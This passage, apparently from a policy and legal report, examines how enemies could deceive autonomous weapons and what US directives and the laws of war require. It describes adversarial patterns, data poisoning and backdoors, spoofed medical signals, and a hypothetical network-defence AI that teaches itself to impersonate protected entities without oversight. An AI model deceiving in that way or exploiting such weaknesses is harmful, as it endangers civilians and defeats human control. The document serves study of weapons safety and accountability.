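Two safeguards worked independently of the agents. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, and that the air force had historically prohibited machine learning in flight because it was risky and lacked independent control. The aircraft also had an automatic safety trip system, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says let engineers fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without creating airworthiness problems. This was possible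 because the aircraft's safety did not depend on each new agent behaving well. A safety wrapper on a weapon offers the same advantage, provided that it works from accurate information.

### What the clean record covers

DARPA reported that the AI broke no training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that a learned controller can follow rules in real air combat manoeuvres, which few people could have assumed in 2020.

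The record is much weaker evidence about an opponent who wants the rules broken. The human pilots were there to fight the agent, and no public account found so far describes a pilot whose task was to lure it into a forbidden shot or below a minimum altitude. A pilot trying to win might have created such situations anyway, so the record is still some evidence. Its strength depends partly on how hard the pilots pressed the agent, which is difficult to judge because the programme manager withheld the results of the first dogfights as classified.

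The pilots also lacked the unlimited practice that attackers had in the game experiments. A pilot in a real aircraft gets a handful of encounters with the agent, and engineers could replace it between flights.

A clean record over a small number of flights is also compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the true probability of a violation per flight is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest plausible p, which is roughly 3/n for large n. Twenty clean flights would be compatible with a violation in about one flight in seven. Ruling out a rate above one in a million, the order of magnitude of the Patriot errors in 2003, would take about 3 million clean flights.

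The announcements of the 2026 flights described at the start cover control, formation flying and tactics, but report no attempt to make the software violate a limit.

### Programmes on deception and robustness

DARPA has addressed deliberate deception in separate programmes. GARD, or Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, aimed to develop defences that work against broad classes of attack, because earlier defences had often stopped one attack but failed against the next. Its public products include Armory, open software for running repeatable tests of attacks and defences on machine-learning models. Armory makes defences easier to compare, but releasing a test tool does not reveal how well a military system performed.

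SABER, or Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, has a more operational aim. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, and DARPA wants SABER to produce one that can serve as a model, with the skills and tools to assess AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions. Such a team could supply the kind of evidence that the X-62A flights do not. The programme's stated purpose does not yet show that any weapon is robust, and the findings most useful to outsiders are also those an enemy would most want to see.

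### Directive 3000.09 and its pending revision

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. A March briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered a new version within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum gives the rapid change in AI capabilities as the reason for the annual review.

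The deadline passed without a public replacement. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency based on Washington Post coverage, wrote that the government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 text is the latest version found so far, though the Pentagon may have replaced it by December.

In that text, the Department of Defense defines failure to include the effects of jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, so a developer cannot excuse a wrong strike by saying the enemy caused it. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The main requirements about adversaries apply from a weapon's design into its service.

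| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Design | Systems with AI must be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing |
| Before formal development | Senior officials verify that test plans cover possible adversary actions |
| Before fielding | Senior officials verify that tests assessed the weapon under such actions, and that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
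| In service | The armed service monitors for changes that call for more testing |
| After modification | Developers retest the software, and a new senior review follows if the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |

An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. An enemy trick that sent a drone into a civilian lorry would fit this definition. The directive calls for reducing such events to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still carries out its mission, not for eliminating them. It rules out minimizing risk by never engaging targets, so the shield that avoided most failures by stopping most runs would not meet this standard.

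The public text assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but gives no figures for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a failure rate of one in a thousand would be acceptable.

On a plain reading, the clause on new countermeasures also has a gap. It requires another senior review for modified versions of an approved weapon. If only the enemy's methods change, as happens when an adversary studies a frozen policy, the duty to monitor and retest still applies, but the clause does not clearly require another review.

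### Exemptions and waivers

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still meet the testing requirements. One exemption covers weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment. A Patriot battery, the kind of weapon involved in the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, would probably qualify. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change would make it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

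The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules. The Pentagon would not comment to Breaking Defense on past use of the review, so it is hard to know how strict the review has been in practice.

Software that recommends targets to people raises another problem of scope, because the directive covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The risk of adversary interference supports this argument, since an enemy who deceives that software could redirect a series of strikes even if each weapon works correctly.

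### Human judgment

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That description fits the 2023 text poorly, because it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which by definition need no operator input after activation.

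The difference affects what an enemy has to do. A commander who uses judgment when activating a weapon can choose an area with few civilians, but cannot notice a decoy that appears an hour later. Requiring a person to approve each shot gives them a chance to notice it, although, as the Patriot crews show, this helps little when the person sees only the software's classification. The directive partly addresses that weakness by requiring data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit, but an operator with a few seconds to decide may not have time to audit them.

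A Senate committee wants to put part of this policy into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require appropriate human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder for the Pentagon to revise than its own directive. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

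### A senator's question about induced incidents

US officials have rarely discussed publicly the possibility that an enemy might deliberately cause an unlawful strike. A week after Trump's memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised it in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego argued that an autonomous weapon that killed allied troops or civilians in a host country could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights there. Foreign adversaries would therefore have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident.

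Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this threat and how it was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He requested answers by 26 June. His letter describes a motive for such manipulation but gives no evidence that any state has tried it. The motive still matters for test design, because testers who assume that an enemy wants to survive or win will look for ways to make a weapon miss and may never look for ways to make it hit a friendly convoy.

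### Britain, NATO and the Geneva talks

Britain and NATO use different words for the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares both wordings with the US standard. The November 2024 version of the UK's Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles on military AI, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

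Oversight suggests that someone watches the weapon and can step in, whereas a commander can be responsible for a weapon even after activating it and losing contact. A deception that takes effect after launch is easier to stop when someone is overseeing the weapon. But the word "appropriate" lets those applying the rule decide how much oversight to require.

International rules are less settled. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that positions still diverged sharply at the session that ended in March. 谭 relays a Washington Post report, based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, that US and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several provisions on the last day of talks in September. One would have required weapons to operate predictably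 and reliably, and another would have required people to review AI-selected targets before a strike. Some of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the US government's own 2023 directive.

An adaptive opponent tries to destroy a system's predictability and reliability, so a duty to demonstrate them would at least have given states a reason to ask one another for evidence that their systems resist deception. The September text was not binding, and governments were due to meet again in November to discuss whether to move towards a treaty.

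### Why passing a fixed test is different

A fixed test checks a weapon in situations that testers chose beforehand. By running many of these situations, testers can estimate the average probability that the weapon breaks a limit across their selection. An opponent instead looks for the situation it can create in which the weapon is most likely to break a limit.

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a weapon always violates its limit in one situation in a million and never in the rest. Ten thousand randomly chosen tests would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding no violations. An opponent who found that one situation and could recreate it would cause a violation at every attempt.

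The enemy also chooses its method after the test, having seen how the weapon behaves. Adding each discovered attack to the test set helps mainly against repeats of that attack, as happened with the repaired Go programs. The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming has the same limitation. It shortens how long a known attack works, but every reprogrammed version is a new policy that nobody has yet attacked at length.

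An adaptive test gives a red team the weapon's software or a faithful simulation, enough time, and freedom to change its approach after every failure. The team must be rewarded for making the weapon violate the limit, since a team that tries to shoot the drone down will find other faults. A report that ten experts with full access failed in six months would not prove the weapon safe, but it would be far more informative than one that said only that the weapon passed.

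The directive could support either kind of test. Its glossary does not define an adaptive adversary, and testers could read "realistic and practicable" as excluding an opponent who trains against the software millions of times. That exclusion might be reasonable at the time of the test but wrong a year later, if an enemy has recovered a working copy from a crash site. The Pentagon's ethical principle on reliability similarly provides for testing within an AI system's "explicit, well-defined uses", and an adversary has good reason to push a weapon outside those uses.

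### Results that would be informative

No public release found so far gives attempt and success counts for a practised opponent trying to make a military controller break an engagement limit. For the X-62A, a count of how often the automatic trips took control would help show how much of the compliance came from the agents and how much from the safeguards, but the Edwards account covers only the safety pilots' switch.

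For weapons approved under the directive, the most useful figures would be the acceptable rate of unintended engagements and the rate testers measured under deception, along with the red team's level of access. Results from before and after each repair would show whether it had made attacks harder, provided the red team could adapt to the repair. Officials could publish these rates without describing the attacks, though an enemy might still use them to choose which weapon to study.

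## Legal analyses of attacks that one side induces the other's weapon to make

If an enemy tricks an autonomous weapon into killing civilians, both the force that activated the weapon and the force that deceived it have contributed to the deaths. Kwik pointed out in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) that lawyers have written much more about the duties of the weapon's user than about those of the deceiver. No treaty deals specifically with countermeasures against AI, so the published analyses interpret older rules.

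### The rules on attacks and deception

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the ICRC also treats the main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives |
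| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful |
| Ruses | Camouflage, decoys and false signals are lawful if they break no other rule |
| Perfidy | Do not kill, injure or capture enemies by inviting them to trust in legal protection and then betraying that trust, for example by feigning surrender |

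Proportionality and most of the precautions apply only to whoever launches an attack, which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. In the ICRC's view, every engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a further decision. At activation, the user must therefore ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it. This includes understanding how the weapon would react to spoofing, tampering and other countermeasures. The ICRC compares using a weapon without that understanding to blind firing.

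### A broken limit and a broken law

A weapon can exceed its programmed limits without anyone breaking the law, for example if a drone strays a kilometre outside its permitted area and destroys an enemy tank, a lawful target, in an empty field. A commander can also break the law while the weapon stays within its limits, for example by sending out a drone knowing that lorries full of refugees match its target profile.

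A strike that kills civilians is not always a violation, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic Rule. The weapon's user may therefore not be legally at fault if no reasonable commander could have foreseen the deception.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that even an expected misidentification need not be unlawful. In Wood's example, an attacker can destroy an enemy command centre with a bomb or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms. The building usually holds five to ten civilians, and the target is important enough to make up to twenty civilian deaths proportionate. The bomb would kill everyone inside, while the drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood concludes that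 the attacker may use the drone but not the bomb, because the drone does less harm.

One objection is that the bomb kills civilians as bystanders, while the drone selects them as targets. Wood replies that a machine only executes a process, that the person who launches it aims at the command centre in either case, and that the principle of distinction binds that person, not the weapon.

The ICRC, by contrast, considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against a type of enemy vehicle when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood discusses a similar case, an anti-tank weapon that may mistake construction vehicles for tanks, and concludes that its legality depends on the military advantage, the expected harm and the other weapons available.

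Hostile interference weakens Wood's argument more than ordinary error does. The estimate of three to five deaths depends on mistakes that the attacker has already measured. If the defenders can make the drone mistake many more objects for rifles, the attacker no longer knows how many deaths to weigh. Wood considers the drone's use lawful only if it functions reliably and the attacker has a defensible forecast of the results, so the same reasoning could forbid using it against an enemy known to interfere with it.

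### Figurines and sentry guns

*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) describes Kwik's fictional test case, in which a force called Alpha occupies a small town. Alpha's AI-controlled sentry guns have never mistaken a villager for a soldier, but one day they kill dozens of people walking home from the market. The only thing the victims had in common was a turtle figurine that a vendor had handed out that morning. Public outrage forces Alpha to withdraw all its sentry guns. Weeks later, investigators conclude that Alpha's opponent, Beta, had made the figurines with a pattern that the guns' software misidentified as a rifle.

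Beta never hacked or touched the guns, which fired only on people their software classified as armed. Kwik nevertheless concludes that handing out the figurines was an attack that Beta carried out through Alpha's weapons. Beta wanted civilians to die, so it violated the ban on making them the object of attack, and the people responsible may have committed a war crime.

Kwik says this could happen with current technology. The real experiment behind the story supports a weaker claim, because its turtle fooled one research classifier, and the makers had full access to that classifier. But the legal conclusion would be the same if Beta had used a cruder trick.

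The story also shows why a weaker side might want such deaths. Beta needed only a 3D printer and a skilled technical team to make Alpha give up an entire class of weapons. Senator Gallego described a similar motive in his letter to the Pentagon.

### When the deception counts as an attack

If a bomb misses its target because of enemy misdirection and hits a house, the law still treats the strike as an attack by the side that dropped the bomb. If a hacker takes over a weapon and fires it, the hacker is the attacker. Most countermeasures against AI fall between these cases because they influence the weapon without fully controlling it. Kwik worries that both sides could then deny being the attacker, and that neither would take precautions to protect civilians.

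Kwik proposes deciding the question by what the adversary wanted and what it could foresee. In the table below, a false positive means the weapon fires on something its user did not want to attack, and a false negative means it fails to recognise a real target.

| Category | What the adversary wants | Is the countermeasure an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon fires on its own side | Yes |
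| Civilian false positive | The weapon fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | If the adversary can reasonably foresee the harm |
| False negative | The weapon spares the adversary's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | The weapon becomes less accurate in any way | If the adversary can reasonably foresee the harm |

An adversary who makes a swarm of drones detect imaginary tanks may not care what the drones hit. The trick might harm nobody in open country, but in a town some of the shots would foreseeably hit civilians, so the adversary would take on an attacker's duties. Kwik gives a parallel from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to divert the bombs from military targets rather than to destroy homes.

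Some lawyers would also count a severe false negative as an attack, because it damages the enemy's military capacity. This classification makes little practical difference to civilians, who face few additional risks from a weapon that does not fire.

Kwik's framework builds on the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 statement of the law by international experts. Under the manual, hackers take on an attacker's duties if they intend to make a weapon strike indiscriminately, but not if they only foresee that result. Kwik would impose those duties in both cases, because the weapon's user often cannot detect the deception before it takes effect. The legal scholar William Boothby takes a narrower view and argues that a "parry", which only turns violence away from its intended target, does not transfer responsibility. Kwik reaches the same conclusion when the consequences are too vague to foresee, but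 bases it on what the adversary knew instead of what it wanted.

Poisoning, or tampering with the data used to train a system, may take effect months later and at a place the weapon's user chooses, so the adversary can rarely predict a particular harm. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger in the system. Because the adversary decides when and where to use the trigger, Kwik considers backdoors the countermeasures most likely to count as attacks.

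An adversary who counts as the attacker must verify the targets, weigh the expected civilian harm and reduce it where feasible, for example by using the trigger only when few civilians are nearby. An adversary who does not count as the attacker does not have to assess proportionality, but must still take constant care to spare civilians and may not set off a deception that would obviously cause a weapon to attack indiscriminately in a crowded street.

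The jamming that diverted armed drones into Finland in 2026 affected satellite navigation, not AI, but Kwik's test can be applied to it by analogy. The jamming most resembles a random drop. Whoever did it may not have foreseen where the first drones would go. After dozens had crossed into neighbouring countries, further crossings were harder to call unforeseeable, although not every crossing causes damage.

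Kwik accepts that an adversary's state of mind is hard to prove, and suggests inferring it from the design of the countermeasure. A backdoor, for example, gives the adversary so much control that they almost certainly wanted the result. But an adversary can quickly remove a physical pattern after using it, and the weapon's owner is probably the only party able to examine what happened inside the system. The owner also has an interest in finding that the adversary was to blame.

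### What the weapon's user still owes

The weapon's user still has legal duties even if the adversary is treated as the attacker. Under the Protocol, one side's violations never cancel the other side's duties towards civilians. Kwik would still require Alpha to monitor its guns, intervene when they endanger civilians and make them resistant to countermeasures. If no reasonable check would have revealed the weakness, Alpha may bear no legal fault for the first deaths. Its legal position would be much worse if it left the guns on after learning of the shooting.

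Kwik limits the user's responsibility to countermeasures that are foreseeable and identifiable. The range of foreseeable countermeasures will grow as researchers publish more attacks. The turtle experiment dates from 2017, so an armed force could hardly claim today that nobody had thought of deceptive patterns, even if it could not have predicted the specific pattern used against it.

States that have joined the Protocol must also review new weapons to determine whether their use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC takes this to mean that reviewers must be able to understand and predict how an autonomous weapon will behave. Kwik is more willing to fault reviewers for recklessly approving a model built on unvetted data than for missing a sophisticated backdoor.

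According to the ICRC, states must conduct a new review when a modification changes a weapon's function or effects, including when the weapon changes itself by learning. Like the US directive, this rule does not clearly cover a frozen policy that an opponent has found a way to exploit. A user who learns of the exploit would still have to consider it before each activation.

### Faking protected status so that a machine holds fire

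An enemy may also want to trick a weapon into holding its fire. A weapon that holds its fire does not break an engagement limit, but this kind of deception could give armed forces a reason to weaken their limits.

White, Kwik and Velenczei describe such a case in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). An AI surveillance system detects a convoy at dusk. The vehicles transmit humanitarian identification codes, move like a medical evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies them as medical, and a second system withholds fire. Minutes later the vehicles, which are uncrewed, launch loitering munitions that kill and injure the defenders.

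If a false red cross had made human soldiers hold fire, that would be a standard example of perfidy. Here the deceivers misled only software, and the treaty defines perfidy as leading an adversary to "believe" in legal protection. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, notes that scholars and lawyers have generally taken belief, confidence and trust to require consciousness and intention. Kwik (2024) preferred a similar reading, arguing that the rule refers to a human adversary and that nobody can fool a machine, because it only executes its programming. Kwik thought the case for perfidy would be stronger if a person had cancelled the strike because of the false classification.

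By 2026 Kwik had joined White and Velenczei in defending a functional reading. On this view, it is enough that a false signal causes the target, whether human or machine, to act as the duty to protect requires. White and colleagues argue that the ban on perfidy exists to keep signals of protection reliable, and that software which replaces a human decision should count as an extension of that decision. Their definition has four parts:

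- The deceivers simulate a sign of protected status.
- They design the deception to exploit the enemy system's recognition software.
- The system responds by complying with the law, for example by withholding fire.
- The deceivers exploit that compliance to harm people.

The argument from purpose is strong, because the convoy does the same damage to trust in medical vehicles whether a soldier or a program held fire. A criminal court might still hesitate to apply the word "believe" to software, since a conviction requires a clearly defined offence.

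White and colleagues also warn of a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an armed force programs its weapons to respect protected status, the more easily an enemy can exploit them by faking that status. If the law allowed this deception, armed forces would have an incentive to make their weapons ignore protective signals, which would endanger real ambulances. Banning the deception reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because an enemy willing to break the law can still exploit a compliant weapon.

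The dispute is harder to resolve when no human would recognise the signal. An attacker might broadcast what seems to be noise but that the enemy's software associates with a medical convoy. White and colleagues would treat this as perfidy too if the attacker designed the signal for that purpose and then exploited the result. But attackers do not always know why a deception works. Soldiers whose sunglasses stop a tank from firing cannot tell whether it has classified them as Red Cross staff or as something with no legal protection. Kwik thinks it would be harder to prove that such soldiers intended to abuse the law.

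A defender could also make a surveillance system detect dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a military building, so that an attack seems disproportionate. This resembles using human shields, which the law forbids. Kwik is initially inclined to think the ban does not apply, because no real civilian is in danger, but considers the opposite view reasonable.

### Deceptions that software discovers by itself

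White and colleagues restrict their definition to deceptions that people intend. Kwik and Wiese (2025), in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, discuss programs that defend military computer networks and can devise decoys their designers never programmed. A program whose goal is to minimise attacks would disguise its own network as the ICRC's if that would best deter a law-abiding enemy. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) presents this as a warning about what such programs may eventually do without strict human oversight, not as something that has happened.

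The robot games make the warning plausible, since the adversary learned to win by lying on the ground, which nobody had programmed it to do. A defence program with a similarly simple goal could learn to use protected identities unless its designers forbid it.

White and colleagues do not settle how much foresight or recklessness should make the designers responsible for a deception they did not intend. A state could exploit this uncertainty by presenting a planned deception as an accident of learning. Testing that claim would probably require access to the system and its design history.

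Designers could prevent the obvious cases with a fixed list of identities that the program may never imitate. Like KataGo's rule against early passing, the list would not depend on what the program had learned. But it would not cover signals that only another machine associates with protected status.

### Tricking a weapon into firing first

An induced strike that occurs before a war begins raises the question of whether a state has unlawfully started one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys (2020) considers the case where an adversary or third party feeds a weapon information designed to make it fire first.

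In Leys's example, Hamas could place a targeting radar on the roof of a school to provoke an attack by Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them. Normally a pilot may fire first if an enemy radar locks on to the aircraft, because an attack may already be under way. But a Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so Israel would have lost the evidence it needed to claim self-defence unless another Israeli unit had also recorded the radar signal.

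An honest mistake would not justify the strike either. International law requires force to be objectively necessary, so a state whose weapon fires in mistaken self-defence can expect to be held responsible. The state might argue that the strike was not its act because spoofing had put the weapon outside its control. Leys doesn't decide whether that argument would succeed, but points out that states would have an interest in making it.

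Treating the strike as a malfunction could calm a crisis. Under a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, the state would pay compensation without accepting moral blame, which might let both governments de-escalate. However, if states can deny responsibility for what a deceived weapon does before a war, they may also try to deny responsibility for the civilian deaths it causes during one. Kwik's framework makes this harder because the user keeps a duty to guard against foreseeable deception.

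Leys suggests requiring autonomous weapons, in certain circumstances, to take a first hit before shooting back. A false warning alone would then not start a fight. The requirement would be easier to accept for a group of cheap drones than for a crewed ship with only seconds to stop a missile.

### Treaty limits and human fail-safes

The ICRC's proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would confine the rest to places without civilians and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ban on targeting people would have ruled out Alpha's sentry guns. The limits on place would also reduce the number of civilians harmed when a deception succeeds, but an enemy could still bring civilians into the area or falsify the weapon's position.

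The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how it treats adversaries. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, warn that an attack can abruptly make a predictable system unpredictable. If a weapon had to remain predictable under every possible deception, the ban might cover most weapons that use learned recognition. If it only had to be predictable under ordinary conditions, the ban would not cover the weaknesses that an enemy looks for.

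Wood argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that is not in the law. Rifles and bombs cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers either, and the law requires their users to do so. Most autonomous weapons in use or development attack equipment, often equipment with no civilian counterpart, and Wood thinks the law will sometimes require using an autonomous weapon because it is the least harmful one available. This is a good argument against the claim that current law forbids all such weapons, but it is less effective against the ICRC's proposal that states adopt new rules because existing law leaves some questions unanswered.

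Such a treaty may be a long way off. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), contrasts expert proposals for oversight of military AI with a US security strategy that promises American dominance in autonomous weapons.

Amoroso and colleagues propose human operators as a "fail-safe". Small changes to an image have made software mistake a school bus for an ostrich, but a person would still see a bus. They argue that there is no general patch for these weaknesses, so a person should be substantively involved in the decision to attack.

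The main objections come from Leys's analysis. Defending against many fast missiles may leave no time for a person to make a separate judgement, and people tend to trust a computer's assessment over their own. The Patriot crews in 2003 had both problems. In the mid-1950s, a US early-warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch, but someone had the presence of mind not to act on the warning. A person can therefore stop a machine's mistake, but only if they have enough time and a reason to doubt the machine's assessment.

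Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy can also attack the software that advises operators. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that a classifier still labelled it correctly but gave the cloudy sky as the reason. An operator who relied on such explanations might reject a sound recommendation or accept a false one.

A human fail-safe therefore works best when the operator has independent evidence and the deception affects only the machine. An operator watching a clear video feed could have seen that Alpha's guns were aiming at people with toy turtles. But they would have had little chance of detecting false medical codes backed by a matching register, or an inflatable tank that fools people as well as software.

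The ICRC's interpretation of precautions partly addresses the problem of speed. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require a slower weapon or method that could feasibly reduce the harm to civilians. Technical features such as automatic deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. The same would presumably apply to a safety wrapper, so a commander could not meet that duty just by using a weapon that has one.
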